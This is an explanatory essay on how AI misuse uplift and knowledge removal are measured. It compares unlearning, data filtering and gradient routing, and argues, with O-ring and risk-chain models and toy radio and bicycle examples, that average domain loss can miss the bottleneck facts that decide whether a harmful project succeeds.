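# Average Domain Loss and Bottleneck Knowledge in Measuring AI Misuse Uplift

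## Misuse uplift, knowledge removal and how each is scored

Misuse uplift is the extra ability an AI model gives someone who wants to cause harm, beyond what they could do without it. The term comes up mostly in discussions of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, filter inputs and outputs and train the models to refuse dangerous requests. Some also try to ensure that the model lacks the hazardous knowledge.

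Researchers usually judge whether knowledge removal worked by reporting the model's average performance on text from the subject or exam questions about it. A drop in this average shows that the model has become worse at a subject such as virology or cybersecurity, but the model may still be just as useful for harm. A harmful project may depend on a few facts, choices or skills that barely affect the average.

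### Uplift is a comparison

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) define uplift as the gain in an adversary's capability over what public research and tools already allow. A model that can recite a textbook, for example, gives no uplift to a person who owns the textbook. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, likewise names the internet as the baseline because it is the easiest alternative to access.

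Sources that agree on what to measure can still differ on how much change counts as uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* defines uplift as performing better than with internet resources alone, so a rise from 20 to 30 per cent correct would count. A stricter test, in a post from METR, which evaluates AI models, is whether a novice can use AI to do laboratory tasks that they could not otherwise do at all. Many people could pass the first test and fail the second. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends describing how AI changes what people do instead of using a yes-or-no test, arguing that regulators do not currently face a single go/no-go decision.

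*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents conflicting uses of the word "uplift". The research organisation RAND has used it for any increase in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute for help to bad actors, and OpenAI for the change in a model's own score from one version to the next, which involves no human user. The paper also objects that the word presupposes an improvement, when access to AI can leave people no better off, or worse. It recommends that every claim specify the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the outcome and the comparison.

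Measured uplift depends on what participants can already do. In three of their four weapon domains, Gupta and colleagues admitted only people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. They reason that people with no training cannot act on a model's instructions and that well-trained people do not need them. The claim about untrained people is plausible, but it rests on an assumption about how well a model can teach, which their study did not test. They also say that including experts would inflate the measured effect. If the comparison group were equally expert, the difference would more likely shrink, since both groups would do well.

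Experts may still gain from a model, but at a different task. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* describes two Anthropic thresholds, one for models that help people with an undergraduate science background make or obtain dangerous weapons and another for models that help experts develop new threats. Even within one study, the average gain across participants can be near zero while some of them gain a great deal, as the trial guidelines explain.

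### What loss measures

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training it reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the network, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The penalty for each prediction is the cross-entropy loss: the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. Suppose a medical text runs "insulin lowers blood" and the next token is "sugar":

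- ordinary model: probability 0.50, loss = −ln 0.50 ≈ 0.69
- model after removal: probability 0.05, loss = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00

Domain loss is a model's average loss per token on text from one subject. The higher it is, the worse the model predicts the text. A rise in loss is hard to interpret by itself, so some researchers convert it into a compute ratio, the fraction of its training at which an ordinary model would reach the same loss.

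Damaging a model's general abilities can also raise its loss on virology. Experimenters therefore divide their material into a forget set, which the model should not know, and a retain set, which it should, and report the model's loss on both. The division can differ between users. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) aim to build a single model that can serve users with different permissions, so the same virology papers belong to the retain set for an authorised laboratory and to the forget set for the general public.

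### Three families of removal

**Unlearning** starts from a finished model and trains it further. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) gives the standard recipe, which is to minimise

L = −L_f + λ L_r

where L_f is the mean loss per token on the forget set, L_r is the mean loss per token on the retain set, and λ sets how much the retain set counts. The minus sign rewards the model for predicting the forget set badly. In this recipe the average is part of the training target as well as the scorecard, and the formula gives a token that states a crucial fact the same weight as the word "the". Other methods work on the model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally as it reads. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, compare the activations that follow the prompt "you are a novice" at some topic with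 those that follow "you are an expert", and push the model's processing of hazardous text in the novice direction. A second term holds its processing of ordinary text close to the original. For that ordinary text they chose general Wikipedia articles, because a retain set too close to the forget set tended to teach the unwanted knowledge back.

In **data filtering**, a classifier, usually a small model, marks text on the unwanted subject before training, and the developer leaves that text out. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) distinguishes document filtering, which drops a whole article, from token filtering, which drops only the marked words. In token filtering, the model may still read the marked words as context without learning to predict them, or a placeholder may replace them. The argument for token filtering is that models learn a lot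 from fragments. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. When different users need different knowledge, filtering requires a separate training run for each combination.

**Gradient routing** acts during training. After each prediction, the training algorithm computes gradients, which specify how every parameter should change. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced masks that block some of these changes, so that text on a chosen subject updates only a chosen region of the network. They delete that region after training. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) apply the idea throughout the network. In one experiment, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology, then set them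 to zero after training. Roland and colleagues instead add a separate module for each subject, which an operator can switch on or off for each user.

Routing is attractive because it tolerates bad labels. With filtering, the whole model learns from any document that the classifier missed. With routing, once a region of the model has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject should mostly update that region too, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They also stress the difference between a model that lacks the internal mechanisms for a task and one that merely performs badly at it, which loss alone cannot reveal.

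### Proxy domains

Most public experiments remove knowledge of a harmless subject, called a proxy domain, that stands in for a dangerous one. Cloud and colleagues used a collection of simple children's stories, with a forget set of the stories that mention trees, forests or woodland, a fifth of the training data. Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a bilingual model and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Rathi and Radford removed medicine while trying to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology. Roland and colleagues come closer to the real concern by using published papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, though their fourth subject is Lisp, a little-used programming language that stands in for a company's private code.

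Much of this is due to cost and model size. To test filtering or routing properly, a researcher has to train models from scratch, and the models most can afford are too small to show dangerous abilities even when nothing has been removed. Rathi and Radford give this as their reason for using medicine, and Shilov and colleagues say the same of their models, the larger of which has 254 million parameters. The main argument for using loss is also that it works on small models. When Rathi and Radford gave medical exam questions to their smaller models, even the unfiltered ones did too badly for the scores to be informative, whereas loss can measure slight differences at any size. Roland and colleagues add that loss strongly predicts how models do on practical tasks.

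Loss is still only a predictor of dangerous capability, and both groups that use routing on real subjects acknowledge this limitation. Roland and colleagues say that loss may not give a complete picture. Shilov and colleagues go further and say that their results may not conclusively show that a dangerous capability is gone. A proxy experiment can show that a method removes a subject, but not that the subject contained the knowledge a weapon-maker would have needed.

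### Bottlenecks

The measurement problem comes from setting two unlike quantities next to each other.

| | Domain loss | Success at a task |
|---|---|---|
| What is scored | Every token in a body of text | Whether a person or team reaches the goal |
| What carries weight | Each token equally | A few points that decide the outcome |
| Usual comparison | An ordinary model trained on everything | Similar people with only the internet |
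| Who takes part | Nobody but the model | A user with some starting skill |

A bottleneck is a fact, decision or skill that the user needs to complete the task and cannot easily get elsewhere. Bicycle repair has harmless examples of all three. The left pedal unscrews clockwise, and someone who does not know this will tighten it instead. Someone replacing a chain has to decide which of several similar-looking chains fits the gears. Straightening a buckled wheel takes a feel for spoke tension that comes with practice.

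Whether any of these is a bottleneck depends on who is doing the repair. None of them is a bottleneck for a shop mechanic. The pedal problem isn't one for a beginner with a phone either, because the first search result gives the answer. Deleting the pedal fact from a model would slightly raise its loss on repair manuals but would not make that beginner any less able to do the repair. The same deletion could prevent a beginner with no internet access and no one to ask from replacing the pedal. A list of essential facts therefore identifies bottlenecks only if it also specifies who is doing the repair and what other help they have.

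*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models misuse as a sequence of stages and treats a stage as a chokepoint only if no other route leads past it. If any of several routes would work, the project can still go ahead without knowledge of one of them, so a calculation that counts only that route understates the chance of success. The paper also predicts that new tools and automation will turn some physical bottlenecks into informational ones, which an AI model is better able to help with.

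Removing written knowledge from a model most directly limits the help it can give with facts and with decisions that depend on them. Misusers would still need practical skill, but how much protection this provides is disputed. Many safety assessments rely on the need for tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that this reliance may create a false sense of security.

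### What outsiders can check

No public document lists the real bottlenecks in weapon-making. This omission is deliberate, because such a list would help attackers as much as defenders. A March 2025 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that even reporting on safety tests can draw attention to ways of misusing AI. The brief, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, proposes three levels of disclosure. Li and colleagues faced the same problem when writing their public questions. They asked experts to flag sensitive items, removed those items, and aimed the remaining questions at precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge.

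This secrecy limits what an independent researcher can verify. Anyone with access to a model's weights can recompute its loss on published virology papers or its score on public questions. But only people who hold the restricted material can check whether a removal reached the facts that decide success, or whether the public average changes with the model's knowledge of those facts. Li and colleagues complained in 2024 that the developers kept many details of their own tests private. Researchers without access can use a harmless subject instead. They can name the deciding facts in advance, remove the subject from a model, and see whether the average and the model's knowledge of those facts change together.

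## Why an average can miss the step that decides success

Economic theory gives a reason to expect average knowledge of a subject to differ from knowledge of the facts that decide success. The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and it exploded because it was launched in weather cold enough to make one kind, seals called O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production in which one badly done task can similarly spoil the product, however well people do the rest.

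### The O-ring model

Kremer gives each task a quality score, q, which is the average share of the product's full value that remains after a worker does the task. A score of 0.95 could describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95 per cent of the time and ruins the product otherwise, or one who always leaves a slight flaw that takes 5 per cent off its value. If the number of tasks and the amount of machinery are fixed, expected output is proportional to all the scores multiplied together.

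The model assumes that workers make mistakes independently and that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. If everyone in the economy became half as good at two of the tasks, output would fall by 75 per cent. The benefit of improving at any other task would also fall by 75 per cent, because good work there would more often go into a product spoiled by mistakes in those two tasks.

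Kremer's subject was why some countries are so much richer than others, and he acknowledged that each of the patterns his model fits could have other causes. The multiplication carries over easily to any project that either works or fails. If a project has n steps, all of them necessary and independent of one another, its chance of success is

P = p1 × p2 × ... × pn

where each p is the chance of getting through one step.

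### The mean and the product

Suppose someone is building a radio in five steps: choosing the parts, reading the circuit diagram, soldering, fitting the aerial and tuning the circuit. The builder has a 0.9 chance of getting each of the first four steps right but only a 0.05 chance of tuning the circuit correctly.

| | First four steps | Tuning | Mean | Chance of a working radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
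| At the start | 0.9 each | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.033 |
| After help with tuning | 0.9 each | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| After help with everything else | 1.0 each | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.05 |

Help with tuning makes a working radio ten times as likely, while help with everything else makes it only 1.5 times as likely. Yet the two kinds of help are almost equally good when judged by the mean.

The mean still limits the chance of success, because the product of the step probabilities cannot exceed the mean raised to the power of the number of steps. A mean of 0.73 over five steps allows at most a 0.21 chance of success, which the builder would reach only by being equally good at all five. A mean of 0.2 would cap the chance at about 0.0003. A very low average would therefore be reassuring even if nobody knew which step was the hard one, at least for a builder with one attempt, but a middling average would not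 be.

The mean also depends on how a tester divides the work. Kremer points out that a waiter could count as doing one task with a q of 0.97, or three (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the bill) at about 0.99 each. The product is the same either way. But if a tester split the soldering into three steps at about 0.965 each, the radio builder's mean would rise from 0.73 to 0.81 without the builder getting any better.

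Domain loss is different because it averages the logarithms of probabilities, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Applied to the radio's five steps, the loss formula gives a mean of 0.683, and e^(−5 × 0.683) is 0.033, the same as the chance of a working radio. A loss computed over the right steps would reflect the weak one. But researchers compute loss over tokens, most of which have nothing to do with the step that stops the builder.

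Suppose a collection of radio manuals contains a million tokens, 500 of which explain tuning. If a removal raised the loss by 0.5 on every token except those 500, the average would rise by 0.49975, which is practically indistinguishable from 0.5, and the model could still explain tuning. If a removal raised the loss by 2.3 on those 500 tokens alone, the average would rise by about 0.001. Real removals are unlikely to be this lopsided, but the average would not show it if they were.

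Tests of AI agents on long tasks give some evidence that average progress can be a poor guide to how often an agent finishes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* collects results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 steps over 15 runs and its successor, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 over 10 runs, but neither ever completed the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps, but GPT-5.5 finished 2 of its 10 runs and Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10. With so few runs, that difference could be chance. The paper gives a range of 0.03 to 0.56 for GPT-5.5's true completion rate, and an earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview recorded only 3 completions.

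### The risk-chain model

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, applied the same multiplication to biological attacks to find out whether the many people with few resources pose a greater danger than the few actors with a lot. In their model, an actor must pass N independent steps between forming an intention and causing a biological event. The chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

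Under the model, if an event happened, a powerful actor would probably be behind it, even though weak actors are more numerous. With fewer steps, weak actors can become the likelier source. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 weak actors for every strong one, and that a weak actor passes each step with probability 0.5 and a strong one with probability 0.9. With 15 steps, the expected number of successes from the strong actor is nearly seven times that from all the weak actors combined. With five steps, the weak actors' combined expected number is about 53 times the strong actor's.

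Sandberg and Nelson also find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do. They conclude that the steps leading to an event need to be both difficult and hard to bypass. The effect of AI uplift therefore depends on which step a model makes easier, and for whom. Making a step certain doubles the overall chance of success for someone who used to pass it half the time, but raises it by only a ninth for someone who used to pass it nine times in ten. Sandberg and Nelson's results follow from curves they assumed, so they show how risk could be distributed but do not measure its actual distribution.

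### Repeated attempts

The radio calculation assumed that the builder had one try at each step. If the builder can make k independent tries at a step and can tell when one has worked, the chance of passing that step is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single try works. When p is 0.05, twenty tries give about a 64 per cent chance of at least one success, which would raise the chance of a working radio from 0.033 to 0.42. A step with a low success rate is therefore a serious obstacle only when attempts are expensive, slow or conspicuous.

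*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does. The estimates suggest that AI raises all four, and that no single factor matters most for every kind of attack. They come from experts and from language models acting as experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. But including the number of attempts shows that any test of what an AI model knows misses part of the risk, because the model can also save its user time and so allow more attempts.

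Workers can even spend the time that automation saves on the bottleneck. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply. When some tasks are automated, the worker spends the freed time on the rest. They conclude that the structure of a job's bottlenecks matters more than its average exposure to automation. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find that the gains also depend on how the steps that suit AI cluster in a workflow, because AI can carry out a run of neighbouring steps together.

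In the radio example, a model that perfected the four easier steps raised the chance of success only from 0.033 to 0.05. If the builder used the time saved to try tuning ten times, the chance would rise to 0.40, about twelve times the original chance, even though the model gave no help with tuning. Removing the tuning facts from that model would not prevent this increase.

Retries help only if each attempt brings a new chance of success. A success rate of 0.05 might mean that every builder has an unsteady hand and succeeds one time in twenty, or that one builder in twenty knows a crucial fact and always succeeds while the others always fail. After twenty tries, 64 per cent of the first group would have a working radio, but only 5 per cent of the second would, unless the builders who lacked the fact learned it from their failures. A missing fact can be a harder bottleneck to overcome than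 a weak skill, so a single success rate can't show how much removing that fact would achieve.

The builder also has to notice the failure. Someone who made twenty tuning circuits but could not test them would have to pick one at random, and the chance of picking one that worked would still be 0.05. Kremer describes production in stages, where workers catch a mistake before anyone wastes more effort on the item. One of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable. A user who cannot inspect the work between stages may build on an early error until the end. Help with checking can therefore raise the chance of success without teaching the user how to do the step.

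### Other routes to the same result

The product formula applies when every step is necessary. If either of two routes is enough, and they work independently with chances p and r, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). Suppose the radio builder had a 0.5 chance of finding a ready-tuned part, which would make tuning unnecessary. The chance of a working radio would then be 0.34, and losing all ability to tune would lower it only to 0.33.

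Kremer's economic examples include this kind of workaround. McDonald's could not buy beef of the quality it needed in Russia or import it, so the company arranged its own production. A redundant worker can have a similar effect, as when one pilot backs up another.

The average misleads in the opposite direction when routes can replace one another. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* presents a growth model that draws this contrast for whole economies. A problem at any one point can cut output sharply when inputs depend on each other, but the highest levels of productivity matter most when goods can easily replace each other. By the same logic, if a developer removed knowledge of four out of five equally good routes from an AI model, the average would change a lot even though the user could still take the fifth route.

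One such route is information freely available elsewhere, such as the pedal fact, which a beginner could look up on a phone. A test that covers only the model cannot detect routes outside it.

### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplication does not require independent steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* explains that the product is exact if each p is the chance of passing a step given that all the earlier ones succeeded. Measuring steps separately, often with different people, and then multiplying the results can introduce errors. The paper's model ignores correlation between stages and uses the same chances for attackers of different ability.

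Multiplying the average success rates for each step can greatly underestimate how many people finish. Suppose building a radio takes five steps, and half of all builders have a 0.9 chance at each step while the other half have a 0.1 chance. The average at each step is 0.5, and multiplying the five averages gives 0.03, but about 30 per cent of the builders would finish, nearly all of them from the skilled half. A low product of averages can therefore hide a capable minority. Dependence between steps can also work against the user, for example when clumsy soldering makes the tuning harder.

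### When the average follows the bottleneck

The case for averages is strongest if a model tends to gain or lose the facts within a subject together. Texts that state one fact about a subject usually state others, so filtering out whole documents tends to remove many facts at once. If the facts that decide success are removed with the rest, a developer can use the average without identifying them, and nobody has to publish a list of them. Li and colleagues found some support for this when they checked 122 questions too sensitive to release.

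How well the average predicts a model's score on a single fact depends on how strongly the scores for different facts are correlated. Suppose researchers made many altered models and scored each one on every fact in a subject. If the scores for any two facts had a correlation of 0.8 across those models, the average over a large number of facts would account for 80 per cent of the variation in the scores for any one fact. With a correlation of 0.3, it would account for only 30 per cent.

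These correlations have to be measured across models that have had knowledge removed. Among ordinary models, larger ones tend to know more about everything, which would make knowledge of nearly all facts rise together, but removal could break that pattern. The average is least trustworthy when developers have trained a model directly to raise it. The standard unlearning recipe rewards high average loss on the forget set, and training can achieve this by raising the loss on whichever tokens are easiest to change. A fact that also appears in neighbouring subjects may survive because training on the retain set reinforces it.

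It may also be that no single fact decides success. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that written instructions for most of the relevant biological techniques have existed for decades, and that the scarce thing is judgement gained through practice and repeated failure. A novice can follow a written procedure, spoil the work and not know why. One reader who had worked with DNA called this a slight exaggeration, since introductory college courses teach much of the technique.

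If Olvera is right, general troubleshooting ability may matter more than any single piece of knowledge, because it would help a little at every step. If a project has five steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success, raising every chance to 0.6 makes overall success about 2.5 times as likely, even though no step was weaker than the others. A model might keep much of this ability after its knowledge of the subject is removed, because people also diagnose faults in radios, engines and software, and the retain set would include text about those. Both the domain loss and a test of the deciding facts could then indicate a successful removal while the model remained useful for the project.

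### Evidence that would separate the cases

Researchers could settle part of the question by naming the facts that decide success in a harmless subject, then removing that subject from a model. They would need to score each fact separately and try several removal methods and strengths. If the scores closely matched the average, that would support using the average. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, similarly asks providers of AI products to report performance by category of task so that organisations can reweight the results for their own use.

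Testing whether those facts limit anyone requires people to attempt the task, because model scores alone cannot show it. Some radio builders might use a model that has lost its knowledge of the subject, while others use the same model plus a card stating the fact about tuning. If builders with the card succeeded as often as builders with an unaltered model, the missing fact was the bottleneck. If it took a full manual to reach that level, broad knowledge mattered. If builders did as well with the altered model as with the unaltered one, and better than builders with no model, the benefit more likely came from general help such as troubleshooting. All the groups would need the same internet access, or the comparison would not measure uplift.

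The records would have to include where each person stopped, how many attempts they made and whether they noticed their errors, because a final pass rate could not distinguish a missing fact from poor manual skill. For biological misuse, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* names expert estimates of uplift at each stage as a key missing input, and its method could not produce a defensible threshold without them.

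## Removal experiments scored by average loss

Three groups of researchers have removed whole subjects from language models and scored the result mainly by average loss. Rathi and Radford removed medicine, Shilov and colleagues removed biology, and Roland and colleagues removed virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. All three groups also convert the loss into an amount of training, because the same drop in loss takes more training when the loss is already low. Shilov and colleagues point out that lowering a model's loss from 10 to 9 takes far less data and computing than lowering it from 3 to 2.

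### From loss to compute ratio

Roland and colleagues define the compute ratio of an altered model M on a subject D as

CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(ℓ(M, D)) / L⁻¹(ℓ(B, D))

where ℓ is the average loss per token on text from the subject that the model did not train on, and B is an ordinary model trained on everything. L is B's learning curve, which gives its loss on the subject after any number of training steps. L⁻¹ reads the curve backwards, from a loss to the step at which B reached it.

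To get the curve, they measure B's loss on each subject about 100 times during training and fit the formula L(s) = A(s + s₀)^−α, where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. They then find the step at which the curve reaches the altered model's final loss and divide it by the step at which the curve reaches B's own final loss.

A compute ratio of 0.1 on virology means that the altered model predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did a tenth of the way through its training. It does not mean that the model can recall a tenth of the facts or answer a tenth of the questions. A ratio of 1 means that the removal did not make the model any worse at predicting virology papers.

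Rathi and Radford report a "compute slowdown", which is the reciprocal of the ratio, so a ratio of 0.1 is a tenfold slowdown. Shilov and colleagues use a "compute penalty", which is 1 minus the ratio.

| Compute ratio | Compute slowdown | Compute penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10-fold | 90% |
| 0.05 | 20-fold | 95% |
| 0.01 | 100-fold | 99% |
| 0.00014 | 7,000-fold | 99.99% |

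Loss falls slowly as training goes on, so a modest rise in loss can produce a large slowdown. If α were 0.1 and s₀ were zero, a loss 10 per cent higher would cut the compute ratio to 0.39, and a loss 26 per cent higher would cut it to 0.1. Even a 7,000-fold slowdown would require a loss only 2.4 times as high. The actual value of α varies with the subject and the models, so a reader can't work out the change in loss from the slowdown alone.

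### How each group kept the subject out

Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on educational web pages. To find medical tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into features that often correspond to recognisable topics. They labelled a sample of text by checking which tokens strongly activated the medical features, trained a small classifier on those labels, and ran it over the whole training set.

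Their counts show why filtering single tokens might work better than filtering documents. About 77 per cent of documents contained at least one medical token. The document classifier marked only 18 per cent of documents as medical, and only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Document filtering therefore discarded a lot of non-medical text and still left medical phrases in many of the remaining documents.

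Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where articles labelled as biology made up 3.7 per cent of the tokens. Their form of gradient routing, selective gradient masking, computes the usual parameter updates for each biology article, then discards those outside the region reserved for biology. The region is switched off for a tenth of the other articles, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. The remaining articles train the whole model as usual. The earlier version, by Cloud and colleagues, blocked the learning signal as it passed back through the network, which also disturbed the parameters that were supposed to be updated.

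For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another that also lacked articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment (the strict filter).

Roland and colleagues call their method gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each layer of the network has a large core and a small module for each subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the paper, but in the main experiments the core learns from it only half the time. On general text, a randomly chosen module is on for a fifth of the batches, so that the core performs well with or without a module.

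Letting the core learn from specialised text is a deliberate compromise. In a trial on children's stories, the compute ratio on the chosen topics after removal was 0.69 when the core never learned from them and 0.89 when it always did, but in the second case the model was also better at everything it was meant to keep.

The specialised subjects were a tiny part of the training data. An 800-million-parameter model was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each subject. Roland and colleagues kept the same proportions for seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

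### Results before any attempt at recovery

In Rathi and Radford's largest models, token filtering (replacing medical tokens with a placeholder) produced a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold on medical text, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size. When the researchers varied the amount filtered from 3 to 50 per cent of all tokens, the token-filtered models were better at biology than document-filtered models that were equally bad at medicine.

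These slowdowns are easier to picture as model sizes. If training data grows in proportion to parameters, as in the standard compute-efficient recipe, training compute grows with the square of the parameters. The token-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters would then predict medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 22 million, and the document-filtered one about as well as an ordinary model with about 330 million.

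On Wikipedia biology, Shilov and colleagues found compute penalties of 95 and 96 per cent for the two filters and 99 per cent for selective gradient masking. Those percentages look close together, but they correspond to slowdowns of 20-fold, 25-fold and 100-fold. The methods also differed in what they did to other subjects:

| | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
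| Filters (weak, strict) | 95% and 96% | 7%, 67% | −10%, −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative penalties are improvements. The filtered models trained for as many steps as the others, so their training included more history and geography text in place of the removed articles.

A method that damaged the whole model would also raise its loss on biology. Shilov and colleagues therefore compared models at points in training when their loss on other subjects was equal, and selective gradient masking gave the highest loss on biology. The result was the same when they repeated the experiment with military history and warfare.

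Roland and colleagues report much less dramatic compute ratios. On children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.77 on removed topics, and filtering, which they treat as the gold standard, averaged 0.78. In a single run on the real subjects with a 200-million-parameter model, GRAM scored 0.69. In an ICML abstract on an earlier version of the method, they report 30 per cent compute efficiency on the removed capabilities.

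GRAM had a clearer advantage over filtering when Roland and colleagues hid the labels of half the training data, as one would expect from the absorption effect. Its ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering.

### Why the figures are so far apart

The 7,000-fold figure for token filtering and the 0.69 figure for GRAM are based on losses averaged over different tokens, so we can't conclude from them that token filtering removes thousands of times more knowledge. Rathi and Radford deleted non-medical documents from their medical test set and then deleted unrelated tokens from the remaining documents, so their loss is averaged over mostly medical words. Roland and colleagues score whole papers, including the ordinary words, and they put general scientific papers in the training data so that every model would learn the format. As a result, a model that knows no virology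 can still predict much of a virology paper.

The baselines differ too. Roland and colleagues compare the altered model with an ordinary model partway through a single training run. Rathi and Radford compare theirs with finished models of different sizes. A finished small model usually predicts text better than an unfinished large one trained with the same compute, so Rathi and Radford's method gives a larger slowdown for the same loss.

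The largest slowdowns also lie outside the range that the experimenters measured. The biggest model in the medical experiment used roughly 900 times as much compute as the smallest, so a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an ordinary model smaller than any they trained. The same applies to the 99 per cent penalty for biology, since the ordinary models behind that curve cover only about a 56-fold range of compute. In both cases the altered model did worse than the smallest ordinary model, but the size of the gap in compute is an estimate that depends on extending the curve beyond the data.

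The headline ratio for GRAM is a mean over all the subjects removed, so a score of 0.30 could come from 0.30 on each of four subjects, or from 0.10 on three and 0.90 on the fourth.

### Larger models and relative scores

In the experiments on medicine and on the four specialised subjects, removal seemed to work better as models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which they can do from other text, while larger models have already learned this and must get more of their further improvement from text on the subject itself.

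The evidence for this trend is weaker than the range of sizes suggests. The experiments included only one model per method at 2 billion and at 5 billion parameters. The reported comparison across sizes uses only the configuration that keeps virology, so the average covers the other three subjects. Yet Roland and colleagues' post summarising the work describes the widening gap as one on virology.

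That post also includes the caveat that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The compute ratio compares each altered model with an ordinary model of the same size, and ordinary models also improve as they get larger. An altered model of 5 billion parameters with a ratio of 0.1 would match an ordinary model of that size trained on about 10 billion tokens, while the smallest model in the series is trained on less than 1 billion tokens in total. A developer could therefore report a better ratio with every new model while giving the public access to more of the removed knowledge.

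For misuse, the absolute level matters more, because a user compares the model with the internet, not with an unreleased version of it.

### What the mean hides

Converting loss to compute does not solve the problem that the radio manuals illustrated. Suppose 10 of a text's 1,000 tokens carry the deciding facts, the ordinary model has a mean loss of 3, and α is again 0.1.

| Rise in loss on the 990 other tokens | Rise on the 10 deciding tokens | Rise in the mean | Compute ratio |
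|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.495 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The first two removals get almost the same compute ratio, and random variation between training runs could easily explain the difference. The third makes each deciding token about 150 times less probable and leaves everything else unchanged. It has by far the worst score, even though it could be the best of the three for limiting misuse.

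Scoring only the specialised words, as Rathi and Radford do, reduces this problem. If 100 of the 1,000 tokens were specialised, including the 10 deciding ones, a loss increase of 5 on each of those 10 would raise the mean by 0.5 instead of 0.05. But the mean would rise just as much if the loss on each of the other 90 rose by about 0.56 and the loss on the deciding ones did not change.

### Are a few extreme tokens responsible?

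Shilov and colleagues considered another way the mean might mislead. Deleting part of a network can make it assign extremely low probabilities to a few words. The very high losses on those words could raise the average even if the model still predicted most of the text well.

Before scoring a model, the researchers trained one extra number for each token in its vocabulary, which raises or lowers that token's probability in every context. This corrects tokens whose probability has become too low everywhere, without teaching the model when to use them. The researchers also plotted the losses of individual tokens in the biology test articles. After selective gradient masking, more tokens had moderately high losses than after filtering, and there was no long tail of extreme values. This is good evidence that the high average reflects damage to many tokens rather than a few outliers.

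Roland and colleagues also measured how much removal raised the loss on each token in three short sentences, one each from virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. The rise was concentrated in a few technical terms. In a sentence defining the success rate of an attack on a model, for instance, words such as "attack" and "misclassify" became harder to predict, while the loss on grammatical words hardly changed.

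The findings are compatible, although one group describes broad damage and the other a sparse set of affected words. A long biology article contains many technical terms, so damage confined to them would still affect many tokens. The evidence from the three sentences is weaker because Roland and colleagues picked them to illustrate the effect.

### Why broad damage does not show that a fact is gone

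A plot of token losses shows how many tokens have each level of loss but not which tokens they are. If 1 per cent of the tokens carried the deciding facts, the plot would look much the same whether or not the loss on those tokens had changed.

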